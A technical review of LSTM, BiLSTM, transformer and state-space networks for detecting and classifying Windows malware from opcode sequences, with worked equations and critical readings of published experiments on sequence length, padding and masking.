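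Another compromise is to replace operands with their general types, so that mov eax, 4 becomes mov REG, VAL. Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, objects that this removes useful details. For example, a constant can identify a particular encryption method, and the choice of registers can reveal how a compiler works. Karbab therefore keeps registers and constants and replaces only absolute memory addresses.

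AsmRAG also uses a contextual embedding, in which an instruction's vector depends on the surrounding code, whereas Word2Vec gives mov the same vector everywhere. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for replacing simpler encodings with a small Transformer, a network that relates the elements of a sequence directly to one another. An LSTM also builds up context as it processes a sequence, so the Transformer may improve less on a complete LSTM detector than on Word2Vec alone.

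In AsmRAG, a pretrained language model turns each function of a program into one vector. The system searches a database for the known functions most similar to each one, and flags a function if enough of its matches, weighted by similarity, came from malware. It classifies the program as malicious if more than 15% of its functions are flagged.

Karbab tested AsmRAG on a collection of 40,814 Windows programs, none of them packed. The database held programs from before June 2022, and the test programs dated from June 2023 or later. AsmRAG reached an F1 score of 96.0%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier that used general file features, such as byte frequencies and header fields. Over the test period, AsmRAG's score fell by 1.7 points and the other classifier's by 4.3.

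These results are encouraging for richer representations of code, but they do not show how much the operands helped. Karbab did not test the same system with the operands removed, and the two detectors used different classification methods. The embedding model also has 8 billion parameters, while Lu's opcode table has 39,100 numbers.

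## The recurrent network and its variants

Encoding turns a program into a list of vectors, one for each opcode, and the network turns that list into one verdict. A simple recurrent network reads these vectors in order and keeps a running summary in another vector, called the hidden state. Each step overwrites the whole hidden state, so traces of early opcodes tend to fade. An LSTM reduces this fading by adding a second vector, the cell state, and using gates to control how much it changes at each step.

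### One step of an LSTM

The table lists the calculations at step *t* in order, in the standard form that de Andrade and colleagues give.

| Quantity | Equation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | *f*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*W*<sub>*f*</sub> *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *U*<sub>*f*</sub> *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*f*</sub>) | sets how much of the old cell state to keep |
| Input gate | *i*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*W*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *U*<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) | sets how much new content to add |
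| Candidate | *c̃*<sub>*t*</sub> = tanh(*W*<sub>*c*</sub> *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *U*<sub>*c*</sub> *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*c*</sub>) | proposes the new content |
| Cell state | *c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*<sub>*t*</sub> ⊙ *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *i*<sub>*t*</sub> ⊙ *c̃*<sub>*t*</sub> | combines old and new content |
| Output gate | *o*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*W*<sub>*o*</sub> *x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *U*<sub>*o*</sub> *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*o*</sub>) | sets how much of the cell state to pass on |
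| Hidden state | *h*<sub>*t*</sub> = *o*<sub>*t*</sub> ⊙ tanh(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) | is the output of the step |

The vector *x*<sub>*t*</sub> represents the current opcode, and *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> and *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> are the hidden state and cell state from the previous step. The *W* and *U* matrices hold learned weights for the opcode and the previous hidden state, and each *b* is a vector of learned offsets. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) produces values between 0 and 1, tanh produces values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. Lu adds a term *V*<sub>*o*</sub> *c*<sub>*t*</sub> inside the output gate, where *V*<sub>*o*</sub> is another weight matrix, so that the gate also depends on the new cell state.

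Suppose an LSTM with a single unit, whose gates and states are single numbers, has processed mov, add and push and now reaches call. Its input is the embedding of call, which is (−0.6, 0.1) as in the previous section's example. Let the old hidden state be 0.4 and the old cell state 0.8. If *W*<sub>*f*</sub> is (−2, 1), *U*<sub>*f*</sub> is 0.5 and *b*<sub>*f*</sub> is 0.7, the forget gate is σ(1.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7) = σ(2.2), or about 0.9. The cell keeps 90% of its old value, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

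If the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4, the cell adds their product, −0.2, and its new state is 0.52. With an output gate of 0.7, the new hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.33. Both states pass to the next step, where the input is the opcode ret.

Practical LSTMs have more units. Dang and colleagues use 16, with embeddings of 128 numbers. Each of the three gates, and the candidate, needs 16 × 128 weights for the opcode, 16 × 16 for the previous hidden state and 16 offsets. That is 2,320 numbers each, or 9,280 in all. The total doesn't grow with the length of the program, because the LSTM uses the same weights at every step.

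### From hidden state to verdict

The final layer multiplies a summary of the hidden states by one more weight matrix and adds offsets, which gives a score *v*<sub>*i*</sub> for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*v*<sub>*j*</sub>)

If a file scores 2.0 for "malicious" and 0.5 for "harmless", its probability of being malicious is *e*<sup>2.0</sup>/(*e*<sup>2.0</sup> + *e*<sup>0.5</sup>), or 82%. A family classifier works the same way, with one score per family.

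Training starts with random weights and adjusts them after each file or, more often, after each small batch of files. A loss function measures how wrong each result is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the file is malicious and 1.70 if it is harmless.

The training program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the example file is harmless, this gives 0.82 for the malicious score and −0.82 for the harmless one, so the malicious score should fall and the harmless score should rise.

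Backpropagation carries these values back through the final layer and then through the LSTM, from the last opcode to the first. Since every step uses the same weights, it adds up each weight's effect over all the steps. Each weight *w* then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the loss *L*:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate η sets the size of each change to the weights. Many detectors use a refinement called Adam, which adapts that size for each weight. *Multimodal Techniques for Malware Classification* (2025) describes a typical set-up, with softmax, cross-entropy and Adam, for an LSTM that classifies malware from bytes instead of opcodes. Training makes ten passes through the files, compared with 100 in Lu.

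A network can also memorise its training files instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Dang and colleagues counter this with dropout, which cuts a random 30% of the connections between certain layers during training. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* also lowers the training target for the true family from 1 to 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other families, so training gives little reward for extreme certainty.

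### Summarising a whole program

An LSTM produces a hidden state after every opcode, but the final layer takes a single vector for the whole file. The simplest solution is to use the last state, which can reflect the entire sequence but tends to reflect the end most strongly. Mean pooling instead averages the states from all steps, and max pooling takes the largest value of each component across all steps.

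If one position of the hidden state has the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 over three steps, the last state gives 0.2, the mean 0.4 and the maximum 0.9. Max pooling can therefore preserve a brief, strong signal from anywhere in a long program, while averaging would dilute it. But max pooling also preserves brief false signals, and it does not record how often a signal occurred.

Lu uses a two-stage design based on the comparison of functions to sentences. One LSTM processes the opcodes of each function, and its last state becomes the function's vector. A second LSTM processes these function vectors, and mean pooling over its states gives the file's vector.

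Lu's design greatly shortens the path from an early opcode to the verdict. In a program of 10,000 opcodes divided into 100 functions of equal length, the first opcode is about 10,000 steps from the final state of a single LSTM. In Lu's design, no opcode is more than about 200 steps from the final state, with up to 100 steps within its function and 100 between functions.

In Lu's tests, adding the function-level LSTM improved both malware detection and classification by type. The full design also clearly beat a simple recurrent network and was slightly better than a convolutional network, which took much longer to train. These tests used the same small collection as the comparison of window sizes, so the narrow lead is only weak evidence that the design is better than a convolutional network.

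Lu's published extraction algorithm writes all of a file's opcodes into one continuous list and does not show how the detector tracks where functions begin and end. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to recover those boundaries from the disassembler, and any mistakes would split or merge the "sentences".

### Two directions and local patterns

At each position in a sequence, an ordinary LSTM has processed only the opcodes up to that point. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds a second LSTM that reads the sequence backward, and joins the two hidden states at each position. For push in the sequence mov, add, push, call, ret, the forward state includes information from mov and add, and the backward state includes information from ret and call. This seems useful for code, because the purpose of a push often depends on the call that follows. A BiLSTM needs the complete sequence in advance,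 which is available once the file has been disassembled.

A convolutional layer detects short patterns. It consists of filters, small sets of weights that slide along the sequence and calculate one number from each group of neighbouring positions. Dang and colleagues use 128 filters that each cover three positions. A filter can detect a 3-gram, such as push, push, call, but it also responds to other sequences whose opcodes have similar vectors. A max pooling layer then keeps the larger value from each pair of neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence instead of reducing it to one vector.

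Dang and colleagues tested these additions in turn on 25,901 malicious files from 20 families. The families ranged from 817 files (Agent and Rbot) to 3,651 (Winwebsec, which is fake anti-virus software). Their baseline was a feed-forward network, which takes in all the positions at once and has no memory updated from step to step.

They tried sequences of 2,000 to 10,000 opcodes and LSTMs with 16 to 256 units. Where accuracy barely differed, they preferred settings that trained faster, and settled on 2,000 opcodes and 16 units. They began with the five largest families and added five at a time. For each number of families, they trained every network five times from new random weights, reshuffling the files each time and reserving 15% for testing. The table shows the average accuracies.

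| Network | 5 families | 10 families | 15 families | 20 families | Lowest and highest run, 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 83.56% | 57.50% | 51.22% | 50.48% | 45.68–53.83% |
| LSTM | 55.73% | 39.28% | 34.47% | 30.55% | 27.74–34.25% |
| LSTM with embedding | 74.66% | 54.89% | 53.36% | 49.66% | 45.82–52.12% |
| BiLSTM with embedding | 89.66% | 79.30% | 75.50% | 73.36% | 69.53–74.74% |
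| BiLSTM with embedding and convolution | 94.32% | 87.38% | 86.91% | 81.06% | 76.34–82.88% |

The plain LSTM did better than the roughly 14% accuracy that a classifier would get on the 20 families by always predicting Winwebsec. But it did far worse than the feed-forward network, and adding an embedding layer only raised its accuracy to about the same level. Processing the opcodes in order with a recurrent memory therefore gave no advantage by itself.

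The large improvement came with the second direction, which added almost 24 percentage points on 20 families. The experiment does not show why. The BiLSTM may have done better partly because it was larger. With 16 units in each direction, it has twice as many weights as a one-way LSTM with 16 units and passes on 32 numbers instead of 16, and the final comparison did not include a one-way LSTM with 32 units. The backward LSTM also finishes at the start of the file, so its summary favours the opcodes there. If those opcodes are especially informative, this could help even if the later context of each opcode does not.

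Adding convolution raised the result by another 7.7 points. On 20 families, the worst run with it beat the best run without it, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Dang and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layer captures local structure while the BiLSTM captures the sequence as a whole. This is plausible, but they did not test convolution without an LSTM. Lu's convolutional network performed almost as well as the two-stage LSTM, so the recurrent part may contribute less to the best result than it appears to from the table.

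Even the best network was unreliable for some families. It identified eight families with at least 90% accuracy, but only 36% of Alureon files, 31% of Obfuscator, 29% of Rbot and 25% of Agent. Agent and Rbot had the fewest examples, but Alureon and Obfuscator each had more than 1,300. Agent and Obfuscator also sound like general labels, so the files in each may have little in common, which would make them hard for any network to group.

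The collection contained no harmless files, so the experiment measured family classification, and its accuracies do not measure how often the networks would flag harmless programs. The network that best classifies families may not be the best at detecting malware.

### Comparing two opcode predictors

The networks described so far learn directly from labels to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. FORENSICS instead uses one LSTM network that learns the patterns of malicious code and another that learns those of harmless code. Each has four LSTM layers and predicts the next opcode from a window of five consecutive opcodes, which moves along the sequence. The correct answers come from the code itself, as they do for Word2Vec.

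The idea is that the network trained on malware should predict malicious code better, and the network trained on harmless files should predict harmless code better. FORENSICS obtains a score from each and chooses the class with the higher one. De Andrade and colleagues do not explain how the many predictions for a file become one score. A standard statistical method for comparing two such models would use the sum

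*S* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [ln *P*<sub>M</sub>(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>) − ln *P*<sub>H</sub>(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

where *P*<sub>M</sub>(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>) and *P*<sub>H</sub>(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>) are the probabilities that the malware model and the harmless model gave to the opcode that actually came next. A positive *S* would mean that the malware model predicted the file better. A sequence of 360 opcodes would provide 355 predictions.

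FORENSICS may calculate something different, because it trains with squared error, the squared difference between the predicted vector and the one-hot vector of the correct opcode. The two approaches are still related, because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the list of true probabilities for the next opcode.

The short window weakens the usual argument for an LSTM, that it can connect distant parts of a program. De Andrade and colleagues do not mention carrying the network's state over between windows. If the network resets its state for each window, every prediction depends on only five opcodes, and FORENSICS works more like a sophisticated 6-gram method. Its high accuracy would then be evidence for the value of local patterns rather than long memory.

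The training set was also small. Each predictor learned from 80,000 opcodes from 100 files, and training took about 128 seconds. The malicious opcodes apparently all came from Bifrose, one of the seven families, yet FORENSICS detected nearly all the malware from the other six. Perhaps the families are coded or packed in similar ways, or perhaps the model trained on harmless programs predicted the other families' opcodes badly.

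Hidden Markov models, an older technique, can also be trained separately for each class. Such a model represents code as moving between a few unseen states, each of which makes certain opcodes more likely. *Malware Classification using a Hybrid Hidden Markov Model-Convolutional Neural Network* (2024) trains seven of these models, one on the combined opcode sequences of each malware family. The system arranges the state sequences from all seven models into an image, which a convolutional network classifies. The network can use differences that would be lost if the system reduced each model's output to a single score and chose the family whose model fit best.

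### Transformers and newer sequence models

Instead of passing a state from step to step, a transformer uses self-attention. Each element of the sequence has three vectors calculated with learned weights: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The new vector for element *t* is a weighted average of all the values:

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *a*<sub>*ts*</sub> *v*<sub>*s*</sub>, with *a*<sub>*ts*</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>*t*</sub> · *k*<sub>*s*</sub>/√*d*) / Σ<sub>*r*</sub> exp(*q*<sub>*t*</sub> · *k*<sub>*r*</sub>/√*d*)

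Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weight *a*<sub>*ts*</sub> is large when the query of *t* matches the key of *s*, however far apart the two positions are. But attention compares every pair of positions, so a sequence of 2,000 opcodes requires four million comparisons, while an LSTM takes 2,000 steps. Transformers therefore often process shorter sequences or restrict attention to a window.

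Published scores on disassembled Windows code give a misleading comparison between recurrent networks and transformers. Demirci (2021), in *Static Malware Detection Using Stacked Bi-Directional LSTM*, trained a stack of BiLSTM layers on the instructions in each file's code section and reached an F1 score of 98.3%. Demirci, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Static Malware Detection Using Stacked BiLSTM and GPT-2*, reported lower scores for three transformers. DistilBERT, a compact language model, reached 70.4%, and two versions of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, reached 76.2% and 86.0%.

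The transformers had a much harder task because they classified one instruction at a time. Each instruction had its file's label, although malicious and harmless programs share many instructions. No network can classify an instruction correctly every time if it appears under both labels. Acarturk and colleagues found a similar gap with run-time traces, where basic blocks were much easier to classify than single instructions.

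The two GPT-2 results are more useful because both models classified single instructions. The model pre-trained on unlabelled assembly code reached 86.0%, compared with 76.2% for the one that started from GPT-2's general training on text. Şahin (2021), in *Transformatör Tabanlı Model GPT-2 Kullanarak Zararlı Yazılım Tespiti*, found a similar advantage, with accuracies of up to 85.4% and 78.3% respectively. Pre-training on code therefore seems to help more than pre-training on ordinary language. *A hybrid framework for malware determination* (2025) continues this approach with stacked LSTMs and GPT-3 and reports a substantial improvement from the larger model.

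Other researchers have kept a hierarchy like Lu's but replaced the LSTMs. *I-MAD* (2019) uses one transformer to combine the basic blocks of a function into a vector and another to combine the functions of a program. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* encodes each basic block with a small transformer, averages the encodings of blocks that lead to a sensitive system call into a "behaviour", and passes these behaviours to a larger transformer. It also uses threat scores from rules that the researchers wrote after inspecting about 50 files per family, so its accuracy reflects their knowledge of those families as well as the network.

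Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026) ran the best large test of a transformer on disassembled code in *Malformer*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens from each file's code section, replacing registers and constants with general types. It distinguished malicious from harmless files with 93.7% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. MalConv2, a convolutional network that processes a file's raw bytes, reached 97.7% accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the team tested RoBERTa only on files from which they could extract every kind of input, but tested MalConv2 on the other files too.

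The complete Malformer system combines the code sequence with a graph of function calls and with the file's bytes converted into an image and a sound signal. Its accuracy was 98.3%, which fell to 96.4% without the code sequence. The team obtained the code sequence for 95% of the harmless files but only 76% of the malicious ones.

Malformer, though a more powerful network, still performed much worse on files from other sources. On a separate set of 18,872 programs, it detected 88.2% of the malware, but its overall accuracy was 68.2%. Two-thirds of the set was malicious, so a detector that flagged every program would have been almost as accurate. These figures imply that Malformer flagged about 72% of the harmless programs.

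A transformer can also skip disassembly. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) adapted a model pretrained on image bytes and gave it the first 50,000 bytes of each program. On the collection that Howard and colleagues used for training, it was just over 98% accurate, with a false positive rate of 1.94%. Its advantage over RoBERTa on code may come partly from headers, stored data and other information that an opcode sequence leaves out.

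The model's errors also resemble those that packing causes in opcode detectors. Compressed and encrypted files have high entropy, which measures how random their bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8. Among files with entropy between 7 and 8, the model missed only 0.08% of the malware but flagged 14.24% of the harmless programs. It seems to have treated random-looking content as a sign of malware.

Neither Howard and colleagues nor Eljamal and Hendawi trained an LSTM for comparison. Karbab compared AsmRAG, the detector that uses a large language model to embed functions, only with other kinds of detectors. These results show that transformers can classify Windows programs well, but not whether they would beat a BiLSTM given the same opcodes from the same files.

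Andam, Shaaban and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured State Space Sequence Model for Multi-Class Classification of Malware*, did include an LSTM and a transformer in their comparison. Their own model, S4, updates a state at each step, as an LSTM does, but with fixed linear rules instead of gates:

*s*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *A* *s*<sub>*k*</sub> + *B* *u*<sub>*k*</sub>, *y*<sub>*k*</sub> = *C* *s*<sub>*k*</sub> + *D* *u*<sub>*k*</sub>

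The input is *u*<sub>*k*</sub>, the state is *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, the output is *y*<sub>*k*</sub>, and training sets the four matrices. Computation grows only linearly with sequence length, which would suit long programs. But Andam and colleagues gave the networks 71 general measurements of each file, which a linear layer rearranged into 32 artificial steps. Their experiment therefore did not test how well any of the networks handles instruction order.

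## Making every sequence the same length: truncation and padding

An LSTM can in principle process a program of any length, but training in batches requires sequences of equal length. To process 64 programs together, the computer stores them as one rectangular block of numbers, with a row for each program and a column for each position, and updates all 64 rows at every step. Detectors therefore truncate long sequences, discarding everything past a fixed length, and pad short ones to that length with a dummy symbol, usually numbered 0.

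Sequences need to be the same length only within a batch, so training software could sort files by length and use a different limit for each batch. Dang et al. and Sewak et al. instead fix one length for all files in an experiment.

Memory also restricts the choice. If a batch holds 64 programs of 34,498 opcodes each, and every opcode becomes an embedding of 128 numbers, the embeddings contain about 283 million numbers and take up 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Backpropagation also requires storing the gates and states from every step. In their 2021 study, Sewak and colleagues used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and had to leave out configurations that combined long sequences with large batches and large networks.

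### How long the programs are

Opcode sequences varied widely in length in the 2020 study by Sewak and colleagues. The table gives the number of opcodes per file at several percentiles. For example, 10% of the malicious files have 503 opcodes or fewer.

| Percentile | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0 | 725 |
| 10th | 503 | 1,069 |
| 25th | 3,454 | 2,336 |
| 50th (median) | 9,884 | 7,327 |
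| 75th | 34,498 | 14,385 |
| 90th | 45,049 | 24,464 |
| 95th | 51,709 | 31,261 |
| 99th | 84,237 | 50,258 |
| Longest file | 286,305 | 63,943 |

The median malicious file is about a third longer than the median harmless one, and at the 75th percentile malicious files are 2.4 times as long. The shortest and longest files are both malicious.

Sewak and colleagues removed every file with more than 44,000 opcodes before training. That limit is just below the 90th percentile of length for malware, so their test left out roughly the longest tenth of the malicious files. They still considered 44,000 steps too many for a recurrent network, and in most experiments they cut or padded every file to the median length or the 75th percentile.

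### What a fixed length costs

Dang and colleagues chose a limit of 2,000 opcodes. At that limit, truncation keeps about 20% of the median malicious file's 9,884 opcodes. A file with 503 opcodes keeps all of them but needs 1,497 dummy symbols, so about 75% of its sequence is padding. The next table shows the same calculation for other files and limits.

| File | Limit of 360 | Limit of 2,000 | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 34,498 |
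|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short malicious file (503 opcodes) | keeps 72% | 75% padding | 95% padding | 99% padding |
| Median harmless file (7,327) | keeps 5% | keeps 27% | 27% padding | 79% padding |
| Median malicious file (9,884) | keeps 4% | keeps 20% | 1% padding | 71% padding |
| Long malicious file (34,498) | keeps 1% | keeps 6% | keeps 29% | fits exactly |

A limit of 2,000 opcodes truncates more than three quarters of the files in each class. A limit of 34,498 leaves three quarters of the malware intact, but most of the typical file's sequence is then padding, and each batch takes 17 times as many steps. Padding every file to the length of the longest would avoid truncation, but the median malicious file would be 97% padding.

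### Why early opcodes fade

Even when a long sequence fits, the network may not be able to use all of it. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its old cell state by the forget gate, so after *n* steps an early opcode's contribution to the cell state has been multiplied by *n* gate values. If the gate stays at a constant value *f*, the fraction left is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Forget gate | Left after 360 steps | Left after 2,000 steps | Left after 9,884 steps |
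|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7% | about 2 billionths | practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 70% | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 82% | 37% |

Even an almost fully open gate, at 0.99, halves the signal every 69 steps. At 0.999, the signal halves every 693 steps, which is adequate for a few hundred opcodes but not for the median program.

Real gates vary from step to step, and training can keep them nearly open after an important opcode. But for a gate to reach 0.9999, the sum inside its σ function has to be about 9.2 and stay there through thousands of ordinary instructions. The same decay affects training, because backpropagation multiplies its corrections by the same gate values as they move back along the cell state. An error at the end of a long program therefore barely changes how the network processes the beginning.

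Max pooling uses the states from every step, so early opcodes can affect the classification more directly. In 2018, Agrawal, Stokes and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Malware Detection Models for Emulation Sequence Learning*, compared max pooling with using only the last state, on sequences of Windows events truncated at 256 events. At a false positive rate of 1%, a one-layer LSTM detected 68.44% of the malware using the last state and 76.50% using max pooling. The fading of early events from the last state may explain part of the difference. Agrawal and colleagues give another reason, that the last state is best suited to predicting the next event and less suited to recognising malicious events anywhere in the sequence.

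### Padding before or after the code

A sequence can be padded or truncated at either end. The table shows each option for the five-opcode example from the first section, with 0 as the dummy symbol.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Padding before the code, to length 8 | 0, 0, 0, mov, add, push, call, ret |
| Padding after the code, to length 8 | mov, add, push, call, ret, 0, 0, 0 |
| Truncation at the end, to length 3 | mov, add, push |
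| Truncation at the start, to length 3 | push, call, ret |

The side on which the padding is added matters because an ordinary LSTM also updates its state at the dummy symbols. If a file of 503 opcodes is padded after the code to a length of 2,000, the final state comes 1,497 steps after the last real opcode. Over those steps, a forget gate of 0.999 would leave 22% of the signal from even that last opcode, and a gate of 0.99 would leave less than a millionth. Padding before the code avoids this loss because the last real opcode is then the final step.

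In a bidirectional LSTM, padding on either side of the code affects at least one of the two directions. The backward network finishes at the start of the sequence, so padding before the code affects it the same way padding after the code affects the forward network.

Reddy and Reddy (2019), in *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, directly measured the effect of padding at the start versus the end, but on tweets instead of programs. They trained networks to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 126,288 tweets for training and 31,572 for testing. They padded every tweet to 93 words, the length of the longest.

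| Network | Test accuracy, padding before | Test accuracy, padding after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, four layers | 80.3% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional network, four layers | 75.0% | 74.9% |

The classes were almost equal in size, so 50.1% is no better than guessing. The LSTM with padding after the text also had an accuracy of only 50.0% on its training data, so it had failed to learn the task at all. The convolutional network does not carry a state through the sequence, so the side on which the padding was added made almost no difference to it.

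If fewer than 93 dummy symbols can prevent an LSTM from learning, thousands of them in an opcode sequence are a serious concern. But Reddy and Reddy report only one result for each arrangement, and a complete failure to learn can depend on the starting weights or the learning rate. Their experiment is a good reason to compare padding at the start and at the end of opcode sequences, but it does not show how large the effect would be. They also prefer padding to truncation because truncation loses data, but padding every input to the length of the longest is easier when that length is 93 words than when it is thousands of opcodes.

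Masking avoids most of this difficulty by telling the network which positions are padding. With *m*<sub>*t*</sub> equal to 1 for a real opcode and 0 for a dummy symbol, the cell state becomes

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *m*<sub>*t*</sub> *c′*<sub>*t*</sub> + (1 − *m*<sub>*t*</sub>) *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

where *c′*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state that the LSTM would normally calculate. At a dummy symbol, the old state passes through unchanged, and the same rule applies to the hidden state. The final state is then the same whichever side the padding is on. If the detector uses mean pooling, the average must also leave out the masked positions.

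Replacing the dummy symbol's embedding with zeros does not stop padding from changing an LSTM's cell state, because the gates still depend on the previous hidden state and the learned biases. No form of masking can restore opcodes that truncation has removed.

Sewak and colleagues describe trimming and padding in both their studies, but do not say which side they padded or whether they used masking. In some configurations they padded every file to the length of the longest, so padding after the code could have made their results much worse if it was unmasked.

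### When padding reveals the length

Without masking, the amount of padding gives the network information about the original sequence's length. The effect is clearest with mean pooling. If 75% of a sequence is padding, 75% of the averaged states come from dummy symbols, so the result differs from that of a full-length file whatever the opcodes are. A network can learn to use this difference if one class tends to have longer sequences in the training data.

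In the 2020 collection, length alone would have been a useful clue. With a limit of 31,261 opcodes, about 5% of the harmless files would need no padding, compared with at least 25% of the malicious ones. On a sample with equal numbers of each class, a detector that flagged every file without padding would classify about 60% of files correctly. That is slightly better than the best of the nine LSTMs in the same study, although Sewak and colleagues tested those after removing the longest files.

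Length is a false clue because it reflects how the researchers assembled the collection. The malware came from one research project, and the harmless programs came from various Windows systems and Cygwin, a set of Unix tools for Windows. In a different collection of 201,549 programs, Eljamal and Hendawi found that the file sizes of malicious and harmless programs overlapped almost completely, except among the smallest files. File size is not the same as opcode count, but the comparison suggests that a network that had learned to treat long programs as malicious could be less accurate on files from elsewhere.

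Masking removes the direct influence of the padding symbols, but an LSTM can still estimate a program's length if its state changes slightly with every real opcode. A short length limit hides differences in length among the longer programs, because they are all cut to that limit. The most direct remedy is to choose training files so that the malicious and benign classes have similar lengths.

In their 2021 study, Sewak and colleagues divided the range of opcode counts into 100 bins, each 2,387 opcodes wide. They removed the longest files because there were almost no harmless programs beyond the 24th bin. In each remaining bin, they discarded files at random from the larger class until both classes had the same number. This apparently left 2,508 files of each kind, with 663 in the first bin and three in the last.

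The matching is loose for short programs. The first bin covers every length up to 2,387 opcodes and holds about a quarter of the files. A malicious file with 300 opcodes and a harmless one with 2,000 would both fall in this bin, but when padded to 2,387 opcodes, the first would be 87% padding and the second 16%. Narrower bins for short programs would remove more of the clue, and a classifier trained only on sequence length would show how much remained.

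### The 149 configurations

With the matched files, Sewak and colleagues trained 149 versions of an LSTM detector to find out which settings mattered most. They varied seven settings:

- the padding length, set to the 25th, 50th, 75th or 100th percentile of the file lengths
- the batch size, from 64 to 1,024 files
- the dropout rate, from 0 to 0.3
- the embedding size, from 16 to 129 numbers
- the number of LSTM layers, from one to four
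- the number of units per layer, from 32 to 128
- the optimiser, either Adam or an alternative called RMSprop

All possible combinations would have made 7,680 configurations, so the experiment covered about 2% of them.

The researchers compared configurations by their loss on the test files, which they standardized by subtracting the mean across all configurations and dividing by the standard deviation. They then averaged the standardized losses of configurations that shared a value, such as a batch size of 512. They considered a setting important mainly if one of its values gave a low average loss, and also if changing it made a large difference.

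Settings can interact, so the best padding length may depend on the batch size. Sewak and colleagues therefore ranked the settings in stages. Batch size came first, with 512 as its best value. Among the configurations with that batch size, dropout gave the lowest average loss and padding length caused the largest spread. They gave the lowest loss priority over spread, so dropout ranked second and padding length third, ahead of embedding size.

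The best padding length was the 25th percentile of sequence lengths when only the batch size was fixed, and the median when dropout was also fixed at 0.2.

But the ranking is weak evidence, because training stopped after five passes through the files. If there were 2,508 files in each class, the training set held about 3,511, and a batch size of 512 allowed only seven weight updates per pass, or 35 in all. Sewak and colleagues give full results for one sample configuration, with their preferred batch size and dropout rate. It had an accuracy of 51.17% and a loss of 0.6929. This network had learned almost nothing, since one that gave every file a 50% probability of being malicious would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.6931.

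The researchers say they wanted to compare configurations rather than produce a finished detector. But this early in training, differences among the networks mostly show which ones start learning soonest. A setting that matters in the first 35 updates may not matter after several thousand, and long sequences may need more training before their extra information helps.

### How many opcodes are enough

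Published findings on the best length range from a few hundred opcodes to tens of thousands.

| Study | Lengths tested | Finding | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Andrade and colleagues | from 7 to 360 or 600 opcodes | accuracy levels off near 360 | the LSTM predicts from five opcodes at a time |
| Dang and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 | 2,000 is sufficient | no published accuracy for each length |
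| Sewak and colleagues, 2020 | median, 75th percentile and maximum | useful patterns often lie far apart | all the networks were close to guessing |
| Sewak and colleagues, 2021 | 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles | the median is best | only five passes of training |

De Andrade and colleagues ran 126 experiments with FORENSICS, 18 for each of their seven malware families, to find the fewest opcodes that would reliably identify malware. They scored 1,000 code segments of various lengths. For Bifrose and Zwangi, about 30 opcodes gave high precision. Other families needed at least 100, and three of them, Rbot, Hupigon and Vundo, gave more variable results. With about 360 opcodes, average accuracy reached 99.97%, and adding more made a negligible difference.

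The text describing the experiment gives the longest segment as 360 opcodes, but the list of settings gives 600. This matters because only tests on longer segments could have shown that accuracy stayed level past 360 opcodes. Bifrose, apparently the source of the malware model's training code, also had an advantage.

FORENSICS uses a five-opcode window, so a longer segment gives it more predictions to score but no more context for each one. The figure of 360 therefore does not measure how far back the LSTM can remember. If each prediction adds a little independent evidence, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of predictions, *n*, while random variation grows only with √*n*. The signal would then stand out about √(355/25) ≈ 3.8 times as clearly with the 355 predictions from 360 opcodes as with the 25 from 30 opcodes. Such averaging would produce an accuracy curve that rises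 and then levels off.

Dang and colleagues chose 2,000 opcodes for family classification, which suggests that longer sequences helped their networks little or not at all. But 2,000 was the shortest limit they tried, so a shorter one might have worked just as well.

Sewak and colleagues take the contrary view, that useful patterns often lie far apart, because the better networks in their 2020 study had long inputs and large layers. But the study changed several settings at once, so it cannot show that longer inputs caused the small improvement.

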